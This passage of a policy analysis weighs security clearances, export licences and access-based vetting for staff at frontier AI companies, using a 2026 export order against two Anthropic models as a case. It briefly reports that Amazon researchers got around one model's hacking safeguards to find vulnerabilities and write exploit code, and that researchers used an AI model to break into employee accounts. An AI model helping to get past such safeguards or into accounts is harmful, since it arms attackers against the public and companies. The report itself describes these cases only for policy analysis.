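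Contractors can also get interim clearances, which give access to most classified work at the relevant level. But an interim Secret clearance does not cover nuclear weapons information, and Congress might apply the same restriction to a new category for AI. Interim access can also last longer than intended. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that an aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process.

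Making existing staff wait for clearance would protect secrets less than it appears to, because they already know the methods and would not forget them in eight months away from the office. The government would probably have to let them keep working while it investigated them.

Official vetting times are approximate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board for cleared workers. DCSA has also changed how it calculates them. An earlier Top Secret figure of 227 days, in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so the rise to 243 days does not show that the process slowed.

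Investigations have become much faster. The time taken by the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases fell from 157 days in summer 2025 to 67 in spring 2026, by the council's figures. An agency official credits artificial intelligence with cutting some checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But the decision now takes longer than the investigation. Even if DCSA finished every Top Secret investigation instantly, a contractor's employee would still wait 146 days.

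One company would hardly burden the system, since its 350 investigations would add less than 0.3 per cent to the more than 120,000 DCSA had pending in mid-2026. Intelligence agencies take longer, quoting nine to twelve months for their own recruits, and Aschenbrenner had in mind a standard close to theirs.

### What the government would have to change

Clearances control access to classified information, but most frontier AI research is unclassified, which is a basic problem for applying the defence-contractor model to an AI company. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trained with its own money on its own computers do not obviously meet any of these conditions. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research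 that is not clearly related to national security.

The government could get around this by paying a company to develop a model under a classified contract, as it does for a new bomber. The results could then be classified, and the ordinary clearance rules would apply. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, made the first step easier with a pilot programme that will sponsor selected companies for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a classified contract, according to Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances*. But the programme is voluntary, and its first topic is defence against drones at sea. A frontier company that earns most of its money from the public has little reason to let the government classify its main product.

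Congress would probably have to create a new category of secret to cover unwilling companies. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone produces it, even a private citizen working alone. Arnold's proposal for a classification system covering models "and the methods to build them" would need something similar.

Secrecy of that kind would be harder to apply to AI. Only a few people had a reason to design a hydrogen bomb, but thousands of researchers around the world look for better ways to train models, and several may find the same one. A university researcher could break the law by publishing her own idea if a company had already found it. The courts have barely tested even the nuclear rule. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen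 bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Congress could instead require vetting without classifying anything. Nuclear power companies must check the background and psychological fitness of people who work unescorted in the protected parts of their plants, and most of those workers have no security clearance. A similar rule for AI companies would avoid the classification problem and would not have to exclude foreigners. But it would give up much of what Aschenbrenner wanted from government, especially the threat of prison for anyone who reveals a secret.

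### Secrecy, delay and state control

Heavy security also slows research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes researchers who need approval before they can run an experiment or use a tool, and who cannot export large amounts of data in case it reveals something about the weights. The essay suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might suffer most. That would be a serious loss, because researchers hope to use it to detect models that behave dangerously.

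Aschenbrenner replies that safety work needs time, and that a country gets time by staying ahead. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave room for caution, but a lead of one or two months would not. He adds that a company that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown alone would fall behind its rivals, but if every American company accepted it, none would lose ground to another. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described the same pressure in a post on X quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

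This is a good argument for a common rule but a weaker one for clearances, because a common rule could instead require tighter access controls and better monitoring, which slow hiring less. It also assumes that Chinese companies are far enough behind, and rely enough on stolen secrets, for a slower American industry to stay ahead.

Secrecy could also silence employees with legitimate complaints. The staff who told Reuters about OpenAI's weak security described who could see which projects. If the government classified such details, telling a reporter about them could become a crime. Cleared employees can take complaints to inspectors general and congressional committees, but those channels are of limited use to someone who thinks the government itself is ignoring a danger.

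Aschenbrenner answers critics of secrecy with the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly withheld his measurements of graphite in 1940. German scientists, relying on a mistaken measurement of their own, chose heavy water for their reactors, and their bomb programme suffered. Some historians think the error mattered less than he suggests, because German officials also considered pure graphite too expensive.

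*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. Clearances for AI researchers would probably persuade some officials in Beijing that Washington was building a weapon. Aschenbrenner expects China to reach that conclusion anyway, so he sees little to gain from waiting.

The clearance system also creates files worth stealing, because they hold much of what a blackmailer needs. Chinese hackers once took 22 million personnel records from the US government, including clearance files, according to a speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Companies that vetted their own staff would build up similar files, probably with weaker protection, so this objection applies to any thorough vetting.

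State control is the hardest objection to answer, because supporters want some state control. Aschenbrenner said on a 2024 podcast, quoted in *Control Plane*, that intelligence agencies must at least "run security for these labs". Officials who decide which researchers may work, and whether a company may handle its own technology, could use that power for other purposes.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why companies might worry about a clearance requirement. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Anthropic lost government business but could keep building models. If it had needed a facility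 clearance to work on its own weights, officials could have threatened the whole company.

Supporters can reply that DCSA decides on facility clearances under published rules, and that employees who lose a clearance can appeal within the government. Those protections limit ordinary abuse, but they depend on officials following the rules, and courts rarely overturn clearance decisions. Congress could reduce the risk by putting clearances for AI staff under a separate body with no role in buying AI, so that a company could not lose its researchers over a contract dispute.

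## The case for export licences for individual foreign staff

A clearance rule would exclude almost every foreign employee of an AI company, whereas export licensing would let officials consider them one at a time. Congress would not have to create a new category of secret information, because export control law already exists. Defence contractors, chipmakers, aerospace firms and research universities have worked under that law for decades, as Just Security points out.

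Few people campaign for licensing as the main answer to insider risk, perhaps because it is already the default. It appeals because it has been tested and its faults are known. But companies tested it on blueprints, machine tools and chip designs, and it may not suit a product that answers questions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on two AI models, and what followed did not look much like careful individual review.

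### What counts as an export inside the United States

BIS, the export-control bureau, applies the deemed-export rule to technology and to source code, the text that programmers write. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the 2018 Act's definition of technology, which covers information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product or piece of software. A blueprint counts, and so does a spoken explanation. The rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as Harvard Law Review notes. So a company can give a foreign employee a finished program without a licence, even where it would need one to show her the source code.

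Many releases need no licence. The rules do not cover information that anyone can get, such as a published paper. For everything else, BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code called an Export Control Classification Number, and a chart showing which kinds of item need a licence for which countries. Most commercial technology is not on the list, and a company can normally share it with staff of almost any nationality. That probably includes most of what an AI researcher learns at work, such as how her company cleans its training data.

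A release happens when technology reaches someone, for example when an engineer reads a design document, studies a machine closely enough to see how it works, or hears a colleague explain it. Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's view, from a 2016 rule, that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, so there is no release if an engineer's password opens a folder she never looks at. This would help a company like OpenAI, which keeps most of its code in one repository, but only if it records who opened which files.

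The rule also applies overseas, where the employee's latest nationality again determines which country the technology is treated as going to. If the London office of an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer, the law can treat that as a re-export from Britain to France, so moving a team abroad does not by itself avoid the licence requirement.

Green-card holders and others whom the law does not count as foreign persons never need a licence. Nationals of friendly countries can often rely on a *licence exception*, a standing permission that means the company does not have to apply. The best-known, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers many controlled items for a few dozen allied countries. Just Security points out that no comparable exception exists for nationals of China, the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. A company could therefore need a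 licence for a Chinese engineer but not for a German engineer doing the same work.

### Deciding one case

Suppose a company wants to show a Chinese engineer on a work visa some controlled chip-design technology. It sends BIS her résumé, a description of the technology and an account of how it will prevent leaks. BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials consider whether they would let the technology go to China, and how likely she is to pass it on. A 1995 executive order gives them 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, although the clock can stop while the company answers questions. If they approve, they can make the company's safeguards a condition of the licence.

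Individual licences would hold up far fewer people than security clearances. In the earlier example, a company has 500 people in sensitive roles, 150 of them not US citizens. Suppose the government has put the company's technology on the control list. If 60 of the 150 have green cards and 40 come from allied countries with an exception, 50 people need licences. If each application takes the full 90 days, the delays add up to about 12 person-years, compared with 65 to 233 for clearances. The 60/40/50 split is made up, but licences would still cause much less delay under most plausible splits.

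The system is quicker because it ignores most of the staff. Nobody examines the 350 Americans or the 60 green-card holders.

### The arms-export rules

The State Department runs a separate and stricter set of rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. They control weapons and the information needed to build or operate them, called *technical data*. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens, so a company can usually predict the outcome of an application.

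Because the arms rules also look at past citizenships, the two systems can treat someone who has changed nationality very differently:

| Employee | Civilian rules | Arms-export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Needs a licence for anything controlled for China | Needs a licence, which the policy is to refuse |
| British citizen on a work visa, formerly Chinese | Counts as British, so an exception may apply | Counts as Chinese too, so the company should expect a refusal |
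| Chinese citizen with a green card | Needs no licence | Needs no licence |
| US citizen born in China | Needs no licence | Needs no licence |

The arms rules do let some recipients screen staff for contacts with certain countries instead of refusing them by nationality.

Export controls could affect even an AI company that makes no weapons. Just Security warns that a model's answers in pre-release weapons and hacking tests could be technical data. The company may not know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the civilian rules, the arms rules or neither. Just Security therefore suggests keeping Chinese nationals away from some of the tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

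### Weights on the control list

The AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list for the first time in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule was mainly about chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted weights that the public could already download.

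The control on weights appears to have excluded deemed exports, which would have let a company keep sharing weights with its own foreign engineers in the United States. No company ever had to apply for a licence under the rule, because BIS announced two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), though several accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, treat the earlier announcement as its end. So in June 2026 the weights of powerful models were technically still on the control list, under a rule that the department had promised not to enforce. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist, told ChinaTalk that the administration was declining to enforce the Biden controls on models while introducing its own.

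It is also debatable whether the deemed-export rule covers weights at all. BIS listed them as technology, but they are a file of numbers that a computer runs and no human can read, so they also resemble object code, which the rule excludes. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. Both are probably right, but a company would have an argument against them.

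### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

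The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

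Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a 90-minute deadline. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something, with immediate effect and no public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

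Lutnick told Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, and expressly included deemed exports, according to the text quoted by News Times. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item.

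The military-intelligence provision is an awkward basis for an order that covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country. Officials could reply that a Russian agency can work through a front company in Canada or a recruit with a Dutch passport. That may be a reason to check Canadian and Dutch citizens, but it does not show that they pose the same risk as Russian intelligence officers.

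### Whether using a model is an export

The order also treated letting someone use a model as exporting it. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code or the technology behind it, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

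The government's best answer is distillation, because if a rival can train something close to a copy from the model's replies, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled programmer can, with effort, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules exclude object code. That seems the stronger argument on the wording of the rules.

Whether a control on weights would cover Anthropic's own staff depends on their jobs. An engineer who handles the weights receives the whole working model, so the control would cover her even if remote use is not an export. A recruiter who uses the same model to draft emails receives only the emails, but the order did not distinguish between the two jobs.

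### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Anthropic's customers sign up with an email address and that anyone can disguise their location. It adds that nobody can "geofence a foreign-born engineer sitting in your San Francisco office".

The institute is right about the customers' engineers but not about Anthropic's. American employers must check that each new hire may legally work in the country, so they already have records that separate citizens, green-card holders and people on visas. Anthropic could probably have cut off its foreign staff that night without affecting anyone else, but it could not sort the public by nationality.

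What happened inside the company is less clear. Just Security reports that Anthropic's foreign staff lost access. Reuters named several prominent Anthropic employees born abroad, including co-founder Chris Olah, but could not establish their citizenship. A spokesperson declined to comment on whether such staff would be cut off. The company's public statements do not make clear whether American employees kept using the models internally. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* quotes one employee asking, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

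Rozenshtein saw a practical problem with controlling the weights, because the government might shut out some of the researchers it needed to fix the flaw.

### Green-card holders

The strict reading of Lutnick's letter, which leaves out green-card holders, has good support, although many news reports repeated the phrase "foreign national" from Anthropic's statement. Harvard Law Review reports that the order relied on the definition in section 772.1 of the export regulations, which excludes lawful permanent residents. Rozenshtein likewise describes the employees a control on weights would affect as neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

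The order therefore almost certainly did not cover green-card holders, but it did cover employees on work visas and foreign staff in offices abroad. Anthropic published its statement within hours of receiving the letter, which may explain the statement's looser wording. A cautious company facing criminal penalties might also have restricted green-card holders until its lawyers were sure, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic did.

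Under any future order, a company that reads "foreign national" literally will cut off people the law does not restrict, and the government has penalised employers for applying export rules too widely.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials in Washington the next day, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a leading role in the talks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal.

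On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

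Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. But he reserved the right to change his mind, Axios reports, and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 but, strictly speaking, not on Fable 5, which was the same model with more safeguards.

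He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but rejected more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of its published commitments concerns who works there. The dispute was about a product's safeguards, and foreign staff seem to have lost access as a side effect.

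This weakens the June order as evidence for or against licensing individuals. There is no public sign that Anthropic applied for a licence for any named employee, or that officials reviewed such an application. Lutnick barred the whole group in one letter and readmitted it in another. If he had thought the staff themselves were the danger, he probably would not have exempted all of them at once.

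### Rules since June

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said that the other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, because an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence, does not require their sign-off. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they ignored the voluntary process the President had set up in June.

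BIS issued a major rule in November, but it was about chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China and some other countries. BIS dealt with remote access by controlling the sale of the chips, without calling remote use an export. This approach is more consistent with its older opinions than with the June letter.

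The November rule also removed weights from the control list. In early December 2026 BIS appeared to have no general rule that mentioned weights or models, or that set out when AI companies' foreign staff need a licence. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### When the technology is also the tool

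BIS's position that the export rules do not regulate hiring is reasonable at an aircraft factory, where an engineer who is not allowed to see one set of drawings can work on something else.

That argument is less convincing at a company whose staff do much of their work with the controlled item. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and it counts code, not the thinking behind it. Even so, an engineer without Claude would have to do herself the work that her colleagues give to it.

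The immediate damage in June 2026 was probably small, because the two models had been released only three days earlier and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The loss would grow as the gap widened between the newest models and the ones foreign staff could still use. It would be worst for people who test or repair the newest model, such as safety researchers, because they cannot do that work on an older one and could remain employed with nothing useful to do.

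Customers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees can use a controlled model without logging in to it, because office software and AI agents may send their requests there automatically. A bank with Indian programmers could break the rules without knowing which model its software had called.

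### Technology control plans

Companies that employ foreign staff around controlled technology usually use a technology control plan. According to Just Security, BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation in these plans. A chip company might put controlled designs on a separate server, limit who can log in, and keep some foreign engineers out of certain rooms. This works because the company knows what the controlled information is and where it is.

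AI models make it harder to know whether information is controlled and whether it has been released to foreign staff. For example, a foreign researcher running a safety test might ask an unreleased model to improve a piece of attack software. If the answer is good enough, it may be controlled technology, and reading it may be a release. The company could not have labelled the information or restricted access to it beforehand, because it was not on any server until she asked.

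The logs that Just Security recommends would deter misuse and give the company evidence to show the government if it had to report a violation. But they would record a release only after it happened. To prevent one, the company would have to check each answer before the employee saw it, perhaps with filters like those Anthropic puts on its public models.

Filters would be a poor solution for safety testers, who need to see the answers a filter would block. A company would have to decide who may run the most dangerous tests, and the export rules would push it to choose citizens and green-card holders. This is tolerable if only a few dozen people run such tests, but it would be much harder to justify if officials decided that any use of an advanced model was a release.

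The plan also has to cover information passed between colleagues. An American may send a model's answer to a Chinese teammate, or an AI agent may post it in a channel they both read. Either could be an unintended deemed export.

### An individual decision

The best argument for licensing is that it is the only government-run option that would assess a Chinese citizen on a work visa individually. A nationality bar would exclude her, and a clearance system would almost certainly do the same. Under licensing, officials would look at her record and the technology she needs, and could approve her for one project but not another. They may also know things her employer cannot find out, such as whether an intelligence service has taken an interest in her former laboratory.

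Licensing also requires officials to list the technology they are protecting and decide which countries should not have it, which a nationality bar does not. Companies can then argue about whether the listing makes sense.

But licensing decisions may be less individual than they appear. Officials assessing a Chinese applicant lack the same Chinese records that supporters of a nationality bar complain are missing. They also start from American policy towards China, so they may refuse a blameless engineer because of where her knowledge might end up. Approval also assesses an employee only at the time of the decision. If she later ran into debt or her brother was detained, this would come to light only if the company was monitoring her.

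### Delay, unclear scope and abrupt use

Ninety days is a long wait when companies replace their best models every few months. If each new model needed fresh licences, Chinese staff might wait for permission through much of its useful life. BIS could reduce the delay by issuing licences that also cover a model's successors, but that would be risky because officials would be approving access to abilities that nobody had yet measured.

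Unclear scope is the more basic problem. The department could mean to control weights, dangerous answers or any use of a model, and each choice would cover a different set of employees. A control on weights might affect a few hundred people across the industry, while a control on use would affect every foreign employee with a laptop. After the June order, companies had to guess which the government meant. The order also alarmed Anthropic's rivals. The State of AI, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff about it that weekend.

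The order was also abrupt. War on the Rocks argues that even if the government was right about the flaw, it needed a standard process for checking the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but says the letter lacks standards.

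Officials can answer that a model that helps people break into computer systems is an emergency, and that a rule open for months of public comment would arrive too late. This is a fair defence of a power to act quickly against a product, but a much weaker reason to cut off the people who built it, since they already know how it works and the government needs them to repair it. An emergency letter could exempt a company's existing staff from the start. Lutnick made that exemption for Mythos 5, but two weeks late.

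For ordinary cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category on its control list, 0Y521, to publish the technical thresholds at which models worry the government. Companies could then check their models against the thresholds and apply for licences before a release rather than after receiving a letter. They would also have to apply for licences for more of their foreign staff, because the list now covers hardly anything that AI researchers work on.

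## The case for vetting by access and conduct

Nationality matters at some point under each of the government-run approaches. Supporters of vetting by access instead want companies to vet employees in proportion to what they could take or damage in their jobs, and to keep monitoring how they use their access. An American who can copy a model's weights would face more scrutiny than a Chinese citizen who designs the company's website.

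Advocates of vetting by access and conduct argue that employees can only leak information they can access, and that people of many nationalities have sold secrets. Nationality is also poor evidence of whether someone has debts, holds a grudge or is taking secret payments, all of which can change after they are hired.

### Three depths of checking

The scheme in Just Security borrows from the federal government, which grades its jobs by how much damage the holder could do and investigates people accordingly. Suppose an AI company employs 3,000 people. About 2,500 use only released models and ordinary documents, and would need just the immigration and watch-list checks. Another 450 query or test unreleased models, so the company would also review their travel, contacts and finances.

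The last 50 can copy weights or switch off safeguards. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would weigh their answers using the guidelines that officials apply to security clearances. It would keep checking them for as long as they had that access.

Someone who failed a review would lose only their sensitive access, so a mistake would do less harm than under a nationality bar, although it would again harm safety researchers most.

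If the scheme applied only to foreign staff, it would miss a Chinese-born American with a mother in Wuhan and any American with gambling debts. Extending it to all staff would close that gap with little extra burden on the 2,500, whose checks are quick.

The grading works only if the company already limits access. At one time, anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. Most of its engineers would then have belonged in the middle group, and the company would have had to review hundreds of people for access they did not need and repeat the review when someone changed teams.

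Another weakness of questionnaires is that they depend on honest answers. A company cannot demand bank records or consult Chinese police files, and a trained spy would have a convincing cover story. So supporters also rely on monitoring what people do once they have access.

### A contacts test in the arms-export rules

Since 2011, the State Department has let some employers screen staff by their contacts. Before that, a British manufacturer that received American technical data might need separate approval to show it to an employee who was also a citizen of Iran. Employers had complained about the paperwork and about conflicts with their own countries' human-rights laws, according to the notice announcing the change, the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011).

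The alternative is section 126.18, which covers unclassified material in the hands of an authorised foreign company, government body or international organisation. The text is in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*. An employer can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have the employee sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen him for *substantive contacts* with restricted countries, which include China. These are:

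- regular travel there, or a home there;
- recent or continuing contact with the country's agents, brokers or nationals;
- business relationships with people from the country;
- a salary or other continuing payments from it;
- continued allegiance to it, or other acts that suggest he might pass the material on.

The employer must keep the screening records for five years and show them to the department on request. Nationality alone does not rule anyone out. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or another of the most restricted countries, the employer must presume that the employee is a risk unless the department decides otherwise.

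Thirty-two parties commented on the draft. One worried that any employee with a relative in a restricted country would fail vetting. The department replied that it did not intend to exclude people for family ties that posed no risk. Contact with foreign officials would bring closer scrutiny, whether or not they were relatives. Employees would have to disclose their travel in full, and the employer would judge it case by case.

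Another commenter wanted to keep the nationality test and cited the recent prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the rules for foreign employees had not applied to them, and that they would have failed the contacts test. But prosecutors had already uncovered those contacts, and an employer with only a questionnaire would have found it harder to reach the same conclusion.

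Section 126.18, which Just Security offers as a model, covers only the employees of foreign recipients, so it would not help an American AI company with its staff in the United States. The company could copy the section's questions, but it would still need a licence to show controlled weapons information to a Chinese engineer on a work visa.

### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research institute, has published the most detailed lists of what AI companies could ask of their staff. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attacker that a company could probably stop, from an amateur at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scale to methods. The levels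 are cumulative, and these are the main personnel measures they add for methods:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Personnel measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | Security training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
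| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Reporting of relationships, strict travel rules, review of publications, compulsory holidays |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Security clearance or an equivalent check, travel restrictions, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Someone who is hiding something often has to be present to keep it hidden, so the compulsory holidays at level 4 give a colleague who covers the job for two weeks a chance to notice.

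None of these measures depends on nationality until level 5, where requiring a clearance would exclude almost every foreigner. RAND allows for "an equivalent verification process", which foreign staff might be able to pass, but nobody has designed one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would need to stop a given attacker, but do not recommend a level. They expect that levels 4 and 5 would reshape how researchers work.

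The specialists they consulted ranked human spying, including bribery, blackmail, seduction and planted job candidates, as the most serious threat to methods. They also worried about honest employees who say too much at a conference or over dinner. Background checks would not find those people, because they have nothing to hide.

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is turning level 5 into a standard that companies could meet by 2028 or 2029. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a working group on personnel security, and Just Security reports that the standard proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also includes personnel security among the needs of a proposed national programme.

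Companies do not publish their levels. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the task force's head estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3 in protecting weights, and that a few might be starting on level 4. If she was right, most did not yet fully meet the level meant to stop an insider.

### Limits that apply to everyone

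Some security specialists focus less on judging people than on making betrayal difficult. After the 2024 report, RAND highlighted reducing the number of people with access to the weights as a step companies could take right away. A company can also keep weights on servers and off laptops, require two people to approve any copy, and log every request. These limits work the same way regardless of an employee's nationality.

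The earlier calculation shows how much they could help. With 500 people who could each copy the weights alone, the chance of at least one betrayal was about 39 per cent. If copying takes two people, a theft needs at least two traitors among the 500, and the chance of that is about 9 per cent. With 50 people, the chance is about 5 per cent for at least one traitor and 0.1 per cent for at least two.

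The two traitors would also have to find each other, so the risk from a chance pairing is lower still. But an intelligence service could recruit both, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

Limits on access also help when an outsider takes over an honest employee's account. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and got into OpenAI's main code repository. Giving each account access to less code would have limited what the researchers could reach, whereas vetting the employees would have made no difference.

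These limits do much less to protect methods, which people can remember. At RAND's level 4, two people may have to approve an engineer's access to a document, but she can still remember what she read. The loss can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

A company can reduce how much each person knows. Suppose it divides the same 500 people into ten groups of 50, each with its own secrets. The chance that somebody talks is still 39 per cent, but one traitor can give away only a tenth of the methods. At level 4, RAND would have companies separate the groups with encryption, so that even a planted employee could reach only one area. At level 5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret groups.

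That makes research harder, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND's specialists mostly agreed that strong measures would work and would slow people down, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the slowdown.

Logging helps protect methods as well as weights, because it records what people searched for. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer arrested in October had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who would probably meet Saudi ministers. A security team can ask employees to explain searches like that without knowing where they were born.

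But most odd searches have innocent explanations. If monitoring software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 3,000 employees in a year, the company would have to question 30 honest people, and perhaps one spy or none. AI tools also make access limits harder to enforce, since an assistant with broad access to a company's files may show an employee something she could not have opened directly.

### What companies do now

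Companies have adopted parts of this approach without publishing who gets checked or how. When Google and OpenAI tightened staff screening in 2024, the venture capital firm Sequoia also encouraged some of the companies it had invested in to vet staff more, according to PYMNTS. Reports of the changes also included fears that tighter screening would feed xenophobia in an industry with many employees of Asian ancestry. By 2025 OpenAI had added fingerprint scanners and security airlocks to its system of information tents, according to Wilkins.

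Frontier AI companies then began recruiting counter-intelligence staff. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that this was new for these companies and that most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI wants a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills and that Anthropic is looking for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Constantin reported in November that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA.

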